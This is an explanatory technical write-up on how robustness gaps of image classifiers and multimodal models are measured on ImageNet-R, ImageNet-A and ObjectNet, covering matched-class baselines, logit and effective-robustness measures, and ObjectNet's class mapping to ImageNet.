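*Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested multimodal models with up to 26 answer options on datasets that included ImageNet and ObjectNet. On ImageNet, options with similar wording lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, by only 2.3 points. Kisel and colleagues found larger drops for newer models, from 3.8 points for GPT-4o to 10.7 for LLaVA-OneVision, when they selected the incorrect options by wording. Harder options therefore lower accuracy more than the earlier result suggested, but the size of the drop depends on the model.

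The proof about restricted accuracy applies to models like those in *Perception Encoder*, which compare the image with each class name separately, because discarding one logit leaves the others unchanged. It doesn't apply to models that are given the list of class names in a prompt. Changing the prompt can change the model's whole reply, so a shorter list could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

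Kisel and colleagues also compared prompts with and without a list of class names, on 31,250 photographs. They first gave the model all 1,000 names and counted a reply as correct only if it matched the right name exactly, ignoring capital letters. They then rescored the replies, using a text encoder to replace any reply outside the list with the nearest class name. A text encoder turns words into lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the third test, the model answered without a list, and the encoder matched every reply to a class name.

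| Model | Replies outside the list | List, exact match | List, nearest name | No list, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.40% | 76.40% | 70.92% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.86% | 66.74% | 68.74% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.14% | 64.31% | 59.23% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.40% | 52.66% | 62.00% |

LLaVA-OneVision often gave answers that were not on the list it was told to choose from. Matching these answers to the nearest listed name raised its accuracy by 9.3 points. More than a third of them contained only part of a listed name, and an exact-match rule marks such an answer wrong even when the model has identified the object.

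Two of the models did better without a list of possible answers. Earlier studies had found free answers less accurate, which Kisel and colleagues attribute to those studies searching each reply for the exact class name. The accuracy of the same free answers from Qwen3-VL ranged from 57.65% to 68.74%, depending on the text encoder and on whether the researchers first put the class names into short sentences. They chose the best encoder for each model using the same photographs they used to measure accuracy, so the highest scores may be slightly too high.

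A free-form answer can also be correct but too general, such as "dog" for a toy poodle. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 10 benchmarks and found that the level of detail was one source of error. Overly general answers would be a particular problem on ImageNet-R, which includes 31 dog breeds.

The form of the reply can affect accuracy even more than the matching does. When Kisel and colleagues asked for a class number instead of a name, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.56% to 7.68%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 74.24% to 70.24%. Image order also had a large effect. When they sent GPT-4o ten photographs per request, its accuracy was 75.78% with mixed classes and 86.03% when all ten came from the same class. The model often gave the whole group one label. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both store their images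 in one folder per class, so a tester who sends several at a time in folder order could accidentally raise the score.

The closest equivalent of restricted scoring for these models would be a prompt that lists the same 200 names for both ordinary images and the shift set, with the images in random order and the same matching rule. Another method forces the model to produce only names from the list. This avoids the matching problem, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that for 1,000 classes it takes 1,000 times as much computation as a direct reply.

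## Which ImageNet accuracy the gap is measured from

On ImageNet-R, the standard ResNet-50 has a gap of 56.0 points when measured from its matched-class baseline of 92.1%, but 40.0 points when measured from its 76.1% accuracy on all 1,000 classes. Its ImageNet-R accuracy is the same in both cases, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the baseline.

### Two baselines for five models

Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet-R paper gives matched-class accuracies for ten models, and Taori and colleagues list 1,000-class accuracies for at least five of them. The table below combines the two, assuming that both groups used the same published weights, which is likely. AugMix distorts training images with random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its colours. DeepAugment passes training images through a second neural network whose weights it randomly disturbs.

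| Model | ImageNet-R | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | ImageNet, same 200 classes | Gap from 1,000 classes | Gap from 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 76.1% | 92.1% | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 37.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 41.1% | 77.5% | 92.9% | 36.4 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 42.2% | 76.7% | 92.5% | 34.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 46.8% | 75.8% | 92.0% | 29.0 | 45.2 |

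Switching to the matched-class baseline adds between 14.9 and 16.2 points to each gap. The increase is similar for all five models, so their order stays the same, but the share of the gap that a method closes changes. DeepAugment and AugMix together narrow the ResNet-50's gap by about 11 points on either baseline, which is a fifth of the 56.0-point matched-class gap and more than a quarter of the 40.0-point gap from the other baseline.

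The order of models by gap could change if they are strong on different classes. Suppose two models both score 80% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 50% on a shift set, so each has a gap of 30 points from the usual baseline. One is unusually good at dog breeds, most of which the shift set leaves out, and scores 88% on ImageNet images from the set's 200 classes. The other scores 94% on them. Their matched gaps, measured from these 200-class scores, are 38 and 44 points.

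### Easier classes and fewer allowed answers

The ResNet-50's accuracy could rise from 76.1% to 92.1% for two reasons. The 200 classes may be easier than the average ImageNet class, and under restricted scoring the network has only 200 possible answers. A third figure would separate these effects: the network's accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes when it may still give any of the 1,000 answers. If m stands for that accuracy, then

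92.1 − 76.1 = (m − 76.1) + (92.1 − m).

The first bracket is the effect of easier classes and the second is the effect of the shorter list. If m were 82%, for example, easier classes would account for 5.9 points and the shorter list for 10.1. An ordinary ImageNet test already produces an answer for each of the 10,000 validation photographs in these classes, so finding m only requires averaging those results, without running the network again.

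Published results rarely include this figure. If timm's matched results in *Validation and Benchmark Results* use restricted scoring, as is usual for these datasets, they give only the sum of the two effects.

The class lists offer some indirect evidence. Dog breeds make up 12% of ImageNet's classes but 15.5% of ImageNet-R's, so the ImageNet-R classes aren't obviously much easier. The shorter list of answers should matter a good deal for ImageNet-R, since a toy poodle can be confused with 119 other breeds among the 1,000 answers but only 30 among the 200. ImageNet-A has only five breeds and excludes many confusable classes by design, so easier classes probably explain more of the rise for ImageNet-A than for ImageNet-R.

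The split also matters for choosing a baseline. A tester who allows all 1,000 answers on ImageNet-R should measure the gap from m, because 92.1% includes the effect of the shorter list. Subtracting a restricted ImageNet-R score from the usual 76.1% gives a gap of 40.0 points, but part of that gap reflects differences in the classes and allowed answers rather than the effect of renditions.

### Points, ratios and odds

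Even with a matched baseline, the gap between two accuracies can be expressed in more than one way. One is the relative gap, the share of a model's ordinary accuracy that it loses. For the ResNet-50, this is 60.8%.

Another option is to compare odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The ResNet-50 has 11.7 correct answers per error on ordinary photographs and 0.56 on renditions, so its odds are about 21 times better on photographs. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, which they call the logit of an accuracy p:

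logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit of an accuracy p, measured over a whole test set, is ln(p/(1 − p)). (This is different from a classifier's raw class scores, which are also called logits.) The logit gap is the logit of the ordinary accuracy minus the logit of the shift-set accuracy, which is 3.03 for the ResNet-50. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 0.20 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75, because the second change halves the number of errors. The logit has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so the gap can't be calculated for the networks used to filter ImageNet-A, which score zero on it by design.

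The next table gives all three measures for the ten models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R. The relative and logit gaps were calculated here from their error rates. Every model except the first and last is a ResNet-50 with one change to its training or design.

| Model | Ordinary images, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gap in points | Relative gap | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
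| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 | 60.8% | 3.03 |
| First trained on ImageNet-21K | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 | 60.0% | 3.11 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 | 60.4% | 3.13 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 | 58.1% | 1.87 |
| Speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 54.0 | 58.8% | 2.92 |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 | 54.4% | 2.67 |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 | 55.8% | 2.93 |
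| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 | 54.4% | 2.83 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 | 49.1% | 2.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 | 55.7% | 2.97 |

ImageNet-21K is the larger collection of about 14 million images. CBAM adds components that help a network relate distant parts of a picture. Speckle noise randomly brightens or darkens individual pixels, and style transfer gives the training photographs the style of artworks.

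The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap in percentage points of the ten models, although it makes the most errors on both kinds of image. The model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is more accurate on both, and its accuracy on renditions is 15.4 percentage points higher.

Expressing the gap as a ratio moves the adversarially trained network from first place to sixth and puts the combination first. Without the adversarially trained network, the remaining nine models rank in the order of their accuracy on renditions. Style transfer and DeepAugment are too close to rank reliably, since their relative gaps differ by less than a tenth of a point. Even the ratio ranks the adversarially trained network too high, because its accuracy on renditions is the lowest. The logit scale returns it to first place by a wide margin.

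Smaller differences also change direction depending on the measure. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that self-attention increases the gap. The gap does grow by 0.2 points, and the logit gap grows too, but the relative gap falls by 0.4 points because the network improved on both test sets. Training first on ImageNet-21K narrows the gap in points and as a ratio but widens it on the logit scale. These results are not strong evidence about either method. With 10,000 photographs and 30,000 renditions, the choice of images alone gives a single gap a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison between them more precise, but 0.2 points is still a very small difference.

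The larger improvements narrow the ResNet-50's gap on all three measures. These come from style transfer, DeepAugment, AugMix and their combination, each of which raises the model's accuracy on renditions by at least five points.

### The accuracy a standard model would reach

All three measures use only the model's own two accuracies. Taori and colleagues argue that a tester also needs to know how well an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would do on the shift set. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shift set, but perhaps only because it is a better classifier in general.

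Effective robustness makes that comparison, using the curve through 78 standard models. These models had learned only from ImageNet's usual training photographs, without any method meant to increase robustness. To obtain the curve, Taori and colleagues converted each model's two accuracies to logits and fitted a straight line through the resulting points. To predict a new model's shift-set accuracy from its ordinary accuracy x, one reads the value off the line and converts it back:

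β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where w is the slope of the line, b is its intercept, and expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit.

For ImageNet-R, a rough line through just two standard models, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, has w = 1.36 and b = −3.90. The line predicts 35.7% accuracy on renditions for the network with DeepAugment and AugMix, which scores 92.0% on ordinary images. Its actual accuracy on renditions is 46.8%, so its effective robustness is about 11 points. Taori and colleagues obtained 10.2 points with a proper fit to their standard models.

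The same rough line predicts that a model with 74.9% ordinary accuracy would get 8% of the renditions right. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 31.4%, so its effective robustness is about 23 points, more than twice that of the combination. Two models are a weak basis for a prediction so far below their own accuracy, but the result is plausible because Taori and colleagues found 22.7 points for a different adversarially trained network, the highest among models trained without extra data.

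Effective robustness therefore has the same weakness as a gap in points: a model can do well by being poor on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues recognised this and added a second measure, relative robustness. Despite its name it has nothing to do with the relative gap. It is the change in shift-set accuracy that a method produces compared with the same model without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

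Here f is the original model and f′ is the model with the method applied. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a relative robustness of −4.7 points, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix has +10.7. Taori and colleagues count a method as useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive. The combination passes this test, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fails it. Adversarial training can also pass, since their network with 22.7 points of effective robustness gained 5.7 points of accuracy on renditions.

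Hendrycks and colleagues took DeepAugment's success as clear evidence against the view that methods like it can't help with natural changes in images. Taori and colleagues confirmed the benefit on ImageNet-R but found that DeepAugment gives no effective robustness on ObjectNet or on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to imitate ImageNet's own test set. The two groups mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about how strongly a gain on one shift set supports a claim of general robustness. The ObjectNet result is a good reason to be cautious about such claims.

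#### Sets with fewer classes

For ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy using only photographs from the classes that appear in the dataset being compared. They also redrew the main plots with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the horizontal axis and concluded that the choice did not skew their results.

Effective robustness is much less sensitive than the gap to the choice between 76.1% and 92.1%, provided that the tester refits the line after changing the baseline. If the new baseline raises every model's ordinary accuracy in a similar way, the points and the line fitted through them move sideways together, so a model that was 10 points above the old line will be about 10 points above the new one.

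How well the line predicts accuracy depends on the shift set. For ObjectNet, it accounts for 95% of the variation between standard models. For ImageNet-A, the fit takes two lines, which meet at the ordinary accuracy of the ResNet-50. Models below that accuracy score near 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the level of random guessing among 200 classes. Above it, each additional point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call the meeting point a knee and attribute it to the ResNet-50 filter.

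A steep line makes effective robustness sensitive to small errors in a model's ordinary accuracy. If the slope is eight, a one-point error changes the predicted ImageNet-A accuracy by eight points. Using a matched-class accuracy with a line fitted to 1,000-class accuracies would cause a far larger error.

### Models that learned from other images

CLIP-style models, like those in *Perception Encoder*, learn to match images with captions, usually from hundreds of millions of pairs collected online. Early studies found these models far above the trend line for standard ImageNet classifiers, and many researchers concluded that they were exceptionally robust.

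Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) question the baseline behind that conclusion in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. ImageNet's validation photographs resemble the training images of an ImageNet classifier, but a CLIP model was trained on different data. Its ImageNet accuracy may therefore be lower than its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. The line then predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted test set, and the model appears more robust than expected.

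To test this, Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. They made a second baseline from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by matching captions with ImageNet class names. They used ImageNetV2 as the shift set. Each group of models generally looked more robust when the gap was measured from accuracy on the other group's dataset, even though every model's ImageNetV2 score was the same in both comparisons.

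Their remedy is to predict shift-set accuracy from both baselines together. With x as the accuracy on ImageNet and y as the accuracy on the other collection, the prediction becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

This describes a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fitted it using models they trained on each collection separately and on mixtures of the two in different proportions. The table shows the average effective robustness, in points, when the second collection was LAION-15M, another set of images with text.

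| Shift set | Models | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | trained on ImageNet | −9.45 | −0.54 |
| ImageNet-R | trained on LAION | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ObjectNet | trained on ImageNet | −1.90 | 1.14 |
| ObjectNet | trained on LAION | 4.24 | 1.77 |

The ImageNet models fall below zero in the third column because the line is fitted to all 107 models in the experiment, including those trained on LAION and on mixtures. The distance between the two groups is the more useful figure. It shrinks from 18.9 points to 0.1 on ImageNet-R, and from 6.1 to 0.6 on ObjectNet.

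On ImageNet-R, adding a second predictor raised the share of variation explained from 22% to 98% and cut the average error from 9.2 points to 1.3. A second predictor always improves a fit at least slightly, but this improvement is much too large to be explained that way. On ObjectNet the share rose only from 85% to 91%, so the choice of baseline matters most when the shift is in artistic style.

The result suggests that CLIP models' advantage on renditions comes from their training images rather than from a general resistance to unfamiliar pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar concern about models trained on Instagram, which contains renditions. CLIP models do still recognise more renditions, which helps someone sorting cartoons whatever a fitted plane predicts.

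But if LAION contains many drawings, the test set made from it may too, and accuracy on that set would then partly measure the ability that ImageNet-R is meant to test. Controlling for that accuracy would remove a real advantage from the comparison. Shi and colleagues assume that the two baselines resemble each other more than either resembles the shift set, and they acknowledge that a shift set may already be familiar to a model trained on a very large collection.

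Adding the second baseline also removed most, but not all, of the apparent gain on ImageNet-R for models not used in the fit. For downloaded models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on LAION, average effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points with the ImageNet baseline alone to 7.5 with both baselines. On ObjectNet, it fell from 6.9 to −1.4.

Shi and colleagues did not apply the method to ImageNet-A, where adversarial filtering makes effective robustness behave differently. The method also requires a test set that represents each model's training data, so it can't be used for models whose developers keep that data private.

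### Gaps for recent models

In 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues published relative gaps on ImageNet-R, measured from accuracy on ordinary images of the same 200 classes. Multiplying a relative gap by that accuracy gives the gap in percentage points. Zimmerli and colleagues don't list the accuracy for each model, but for models of this kind it should lie between 90% and 100%, which leaves only a narrow range for each gap in points.

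| Model | Relative gap on ImageNet-R | Gap in points if ordinary accuracy is 90–100% |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, EVA02-L-14 | 6.3% | 5.7–6.3 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 8.3% | 7.5–8.3 |
| CLIP, Apple DFN, 2 billion images | 9.0% | 8.1–9.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 9.5% | 8.6–9.5 |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 30.8% | 27.7–30.8 |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet only | 35.2% | 31.7–35.2 |

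Even the weaker BEiTv2 model loses a much smaller share of its accuracy than the original ResNet-50, and the four CLIP models lose a smaller share still. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large training collections may include some artistic renditions, which fits the objection about unfamiliar baselines.

A relative gap can hide some failures. When the same photograph exists with and without an alteration, a tester can count how many correct answers turn into errors. Comparing overall accuracies understates this count, because some errors also turn into correct answers. Zimmerli and colleagues checked the difference on 19 kinds of altered photograph and found that comparing accuracies gave a figure 3.1 points too low on average. This check is not possible on ImageNet-R, because its renditions have no matching photographs.

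Many papers on new models report a shift-set score and ImageNet accuracy on all 1,000 classes, but no matched baseline. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the matched gap is still at most 100 minus the shift-set score. For the largest model in *Perception Encoder*, the matched gap is therefore at most 7.4 points on ImageNet-A, 3.5 on ImageNet-R and 11.8 on ObjectNet's 113 shared classes.

High scores on ImageNet-A predate that model. OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet a*, a list of published results, has a March 2022 entry of 94.17% for BASIC-L, which its developers made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies. With this score, the matched gap can be at most 5.8 points. Both models score above the human estimate of about 90%.

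The largest *Perception Encoder* model has a gap of −11.1 points on ImageNet-R when the gap is measured from its accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes drawings and toys look much easier for it than photographs. If the model does at least as well as the old ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, its matched gap, measured from those photographs, is between −4.4 and 3.5 points.

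## Matching ObjectNet's household objects to ImageNet classes

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200 of ImageNet's classes, so a tester needs only the right class list to score them. ObjectNet's classes come from a list of common household objects, and many have no exact counterpart in ImageNet, so its scores also depend on how the tester maps its classes to ImageNet's.

### From 313 classes to 113

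Barbu and colleagues started with 420 household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move, such as beds, or were unsafe, private, alive or confusing to the workers. They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because few people had them. Of the 313 classes that remained, 113 match ImageNet classes.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, counted 18,574 photographs in these 113 classes. The other 31,426, or 63% of ObjectNet, can't be used to test an ordinary ImageNet classifier because they show objects that ImageNet has no class for, such as forks, scissors, toothbrushes and eggs. A few of the exclusions are debatable. For example, ObjectNet's "landline phone" was left unmatched, although ImageNet's "dial telephone" class would fit the older phones.

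The matching excludes even more ImageNet classes, since the 113 ObjectNet classes correspond to only 125 of ImageNet's 1,000. None of the 125 is an animal. The ObjectNet gap therefore covers only movable household objects, and a network that was fragile only on animals would show no gap.

### What the mapping file contains

Borji's code repository, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), includes a copy of ObjectNet's official class mapping. Of its 113 entries, 104 match an ObjectNet class to one ImageNet class, and nine match it to two or three. The nine are alarm clock, bicycle, chair, helmet, pen, skirt, still camera, tie and wheel.

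| ObjectNet class | ImageNet classes that count as correct |
|---|---|
| Chair | barber chair, folding chair, rocking chair |
| Skirt | hoopskirt, miniskirt, overskirt |
| Bicycle | mountain bike, tandem bicycle |
| French press | espresso maker |
| Pop can | pop bottle |
| Winter glove | mitten |
| Plate | plate |

It is fair to accept "rocking chair" for a photograph labelled "chair", because a rocking chair is a chair, but most chairs in people's homes are none of the three kinds listed. A classifier that had learned ImageNet's classes perfectly would have no correct answer for a plain dining chair, and could score only by choosing the nearest wrong class. The same is true of an ordinary road bicycle, a knee-length skirt and a French press, which doesn't make espresso.

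The mapping also leaves out some correct answers. ImageNet's class list, which the dataset page *imagenet 1k* gives in full, has both "laptop" and "notebook computer", both "monitor" and "screen", and both "sunglasses" and "sunglass". The mapping includes only one class from each pair. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which scores answers on ImageNet's own photographs, counts an answer as correct if it means the same as the label or something broader, so "tusker", which means any animal with tusks, is a correct answer for an African elephant. Under that rule, "notebook computer" would be correct for an ObjectNet laptop.

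### Answers outside the mapping

On ObjectNet, a tester can let the classifier give any of its 1,000 answers or use restricted scoring, which compares only the 125 logits in the mapping. Borji's code takes the largest of all 1,000 logits, so an answer outside the mapping, such as "notebook computer" or "dining table", counts as an error.

Restricted scoring largely solves the problem of missing synonyms, but it helps less with the dining chair. For the prediction to count as correct, one of the three chair classes must still score higher than "park bench" and every other class in the mapping, and the network never learned that a dining chair belongs with any of the three.

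The restriction also can't separate ObjectNet classes that overlap. While drawing boxes around the objects, Borji (2020) noticed several groups of classes that are easy to confuse. One group is padlocks and combination locks, and another is sandals, running shoes and men's dress shoes. A padlock that opens with a combination fits two classes in the mapping, but only one counts as correct for each photograph.

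Borji's code counts an answer as correct if its name appears anywhere in the text of the mapping entry. With ImageNet's usual class names, it would therefore accept "plate" for a plate rack, "cup" for a measuring cup and even "bee" for a beer bottle. Networks will rarely mistake a beer bottle for a bee, but they may answer "plate" for a plate rack because it often has plates in it. The effect on average accuracy is small, since 20 extra points on each of two classes would raise the average over 113 classes by less than 0.4 points.

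Borji's code calculates that average by finding the accuracy for each class and then averaging over classes, so every class has the same weight. Averaging over photographs instead would give "envelope", the largest class with 284 photographs, about five times the weight of the dish-drying rack, which has 55. The two methods give the same result on ImageNet's validation photographs because the classes are all the same size.

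### Combining several matching classes

For the nine ObjectNet classes with more than one match, the tester needs a rule for turning two or three scores into one. If M(c) is the set of ImageNet classes that match ObjectNet class c, and pₖ is the probability the network gives to ImageNet class k, the two obvious rules are

maximum: score(c) = the largest pₖ for k in M(c)

sum: score(c) = the total of pₖ over all k in M(c).

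Suppose a network gives these invented probabilities for a photograph labelled "chair", with no other class above 5%.

| ImageNet class | Probability | ObjectNet class |
|---|---|---|
| park bench | 30% | bench |
| folding chair | 25% | chair |
| rocking chair | 20% | chair |
| barber chair | 5% | chair |

The maximum rule gives "bench" 30% and "chair" 25%, so the answer is "bench" and the photograph counts as an error. The sum rule gives "chair" 50%, so the photograph counts as correct. If the photograph had shown a bench, only the maximum rule would have given the correct answer.

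The maximum rule gives the same result as looking up the network's top prediction in the mapping, which is how Borji's code works. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reports that Taori and colleagues also used the maximum for two video datasets with broad classes. In one of those datasets, the closest ImageNet classes to "person" are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, which are much worse matches than those in ObjectNet's mapping.

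The sum rule makes more sense if the probabilities are reliable, since the chance that something is a chair is the chance that it is any kind of chair. But it favors objects that ImageNet divides into more classes, so "chair", which adds up the probabilities of three ImageNet classes, has an advantage over "bench", which has only one.

The sum rule can move "chair" ahead of a rival only if the rival's probability is less than three times that of the best chair class, because the sum of three probabilities is at most three times the largest. In logits, the rival's lead must be smaller than ln 3, or about 1.1. For a class with two matches, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7. Only photographs from the nine classes can change from wrong to right, and these make up about 8% of the total if the classes are of average size. Some photographs from other classes will change from right to wrong. The choice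 of rule might therefore move the ObjectNet gap by about a point, but it can't explain a gap of 40.

Top-5 accuracy needs more care because several ImageNet classes can match the same object. If the tester picks the five most probable ImageNet classes and then converts them to ObjectNet classes, three of the five guesses may mean "chair". Combining the matching classes before picking gives the network five different ObjectNet guesses. The template for entries to the later ObjectNet Challenge applies the softmax and then converts the predicted ImageNet class numbers to ObjectNet's numbering, according to *Creating your Docker image from the PyTorch template*. This conversion does not by itself add up the probabilities of matching classes.

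### The red border and the matched baseline

The published description of ObjectNet gives the width of the red border around each image as one pixel, but the notes with timm's copy of the dataset list it as two pixels in the original files. Code that trims only one pixel would therefore leave a thin red frame.

With the standard preparation, the frame makes no practical difference, because the centre crop removes at least 16 pixels from every edge, including the frame. The frame remains if the tester instead resizes the whole photograph to a square without cropping. ImageNet's training photographs have no such frame, so it could affect the logits, though a line this thin probably has little effect.

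Barbu and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes and found them slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. The matched baseline is therefore slightly lower than the usual ImageNet accuracy, which makes the gap slightly smaller. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, switching to the matched baseline added about 16 points to the gap of a ResNet-50. This difference suggests that Barbu and colleagues let the networks give any of the 1,000 answers, because limiting them to 125 would almost certainly have raised their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

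As with restricted scoring, a fair comparison applies the mapping to both test sets. If "folding chair" is a correct answer for a rocking chair in ObjectNet, it should also be correct for a rocking chair in ImageNet.

### Easy and hard classes

Accuracy varies widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. In Barbu and colleagues' test, a ResNet-152 scored between 60% and 80% on classes such as plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates.

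An inexact match between an ObjectNet class and an ImageNet class can cause a low score, but it doesn't always, and some classes score low without one. It clearly explains the low score for the French press, which is matched to "espresso maker". A network that chooses that label is marked correct even though it has misidentified the object, so we can learn little about the network from a low score on this class. But "pitcher" and "plate" have the same names in both datasets, and their scores are just as low. "Drill" is matched to the narrower "power drill", yet it is one of the easiest classes.

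Two classes with the same name can still contain different things. If ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, a network may have learned to recognise the food instead of the plate, and would fail on an empty plate lying on a bed. The mapping is still correct, because "plate" is the right label for the empty plate and is one of the network's possible outputs. A shift set is supposed to reveal failures of this kind.

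A simple calculation gives a rough limit on how much the inexact matches lower average accuracy. When all 113 classes have equal weight, each contributes at most 0.88 points to the average, so correcting the French press alone could add less than one point. By a generous count, about 25 entries pair an ObjectNet class with a narrower or different ImageNet class. If each of these lost 50 points of accuracy for that reason alone, the average would fall by 11 points, about a quarter of the published gap of 40 to 45 points.

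The accuracy lost to loose matches is probably smaller. A notebook in *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* contains the output of an unfinished run in which AlexNet, a network from 2012, classified photographs cropped to the object. The run covers 25 classes if we leave out one that has only three photographs. On the 16 classes whose names match closely, AlexNet's average accuracy was 18.5%. On the nine with a looser match, such as "bench" with "park bench" and "bread loaf" with "French loaf", it was 7.6%. If AlexNet did as well on those nine as on the other 16, its overall average would rise by about four points.

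This is weak evidence, since the sample is small, the network is old and someone else might sort the classes differently. The loosely matched classes may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, though AlexNet also did badly on some exact matches, recognising fewer than 2% of the candles.

Another way to measure the mismatch is to derive the mapping from a network's predictions. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) does this for other datasets by finding the assignment of ImageNet classes to the new dataset's classes that gives an ImageNet network the highest accuracy, which it calls the assignment accuracy. If a network's assignment accuracy on ObjectNet were far above its accuracy with the official mapping, the official mapping would be a plausible cause of the gap. But this method can hide real errors. If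 a network regularly mistook plates for frisbees, the search might assign "frisbee" to "plate", and those mistakes would count as correct.

### Retraining the last layer

Barbu and colleagues ran an experiment that did not need the class mapping. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its photographs, but they made one exception for their own experiment. They took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, kept the layers that extract image features, and retrained only the last layer, which turns those features into a score for each class. The new layer learned ObjectNet's classes directly from ObjectNet photographs.

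| Training photographs per class | Top-1 accuracy, matching classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29% | no ImageNet answers for 200 classes |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Retraining the network on ObjectNet photographs removes the need to match class names, because the network learns ObjectNet's own labels, such as "chair" for a dining chair. Even with 64 examples of each class, it still gets half of the photographs wrong, and those errors can't come from matching class names. This is the best evidence that label mismatch is not the main reason for the low scores.

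The mismatch may still matter. An accuracy of 29% and a gap of 40 to 45 points imply that the ResNet-152 scored roughly 69% to 74% on ordinary photographs of the matching classes. Retraining on 64 photographs per class added 21 points, about half of the gap, and some of that gain may come from correcting the class definitions.

But the 21 points have other causes too. The new layer has fewer possible answers than the original 1,000, which by itself raises accuracy. It could also adapt to phone pictures of objects in odd positions. However, it learned each class from at most 64 photographs, compared with around 1,300 for the original, which works against these gains. The 21 points therefore neither measure the mismatch nor set a strict upper limit on it. Scoring the original network on only the 125 mapped logits, with the same test photographs, would at least isolate the effect of having fewer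 possible answers.

The lower scores on all 313 classes are harder to interpret because the network has more classes to choose from, 200 of which are new to it. Many of the additional classes also resemble one another, such as notebooks and notepads, or the several kinds of bag. None of these results depends on the mapping, so mismatched labels did not cause the drop from 50% to 31%. The drop does suggest that scores on the 113 matching classes overstate how well the network's features work on household objects in general.

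Barbu and colleagues take these small gains as further evidence that the random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints make ObjectNet difficult. They cite a survey of 11 datasets in which eight photographs per class raised accuracy by about 37 points, against only 10 on ObjectNet. The comparison looks uneven because the survey's gains appear to start from a network trained on a single photograph per class, whereas the ResNet-152's last layer had already learned most of these objects from ImageNet. One would expect a smaller gain from that better start. The experiment makes label mismatch an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't show which of the remaining differences between the datasets is responsible.

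### Using ObjectNet's own class names

CLIP allows a more direct test because it can classify images using any list of class names. The tester can give it ImageNet's names and use the mapping to combine its predictions into ObjectNet classes, or give it ObjectNet's own names, such as "chair" and "French press".

Radford and colleagues found that using the class names chosen by ObjectNet's creators raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points. They found this curious because they considered ObjectNet's classes already closely matched to ImageNet's. Across the seven distribution-shift datasets they tested, customising the class names to each dataset raised effective robustness by 5 points on average, but most of that gain came from a few datasets. The mismatch with ImageNet was largest in the video datasets, where one class may cover many ImageNet classes.

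Both tests used the same photographs and CLIP image features, so the 2.3-point gain comes entirely from the names and the pooling. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, Yang and McDonagh, 2023) describes models of this kind as highly sensitive to the choice of class names, so part of the gain may come from better wording for the same object rather than from correcting mismatched definitions.

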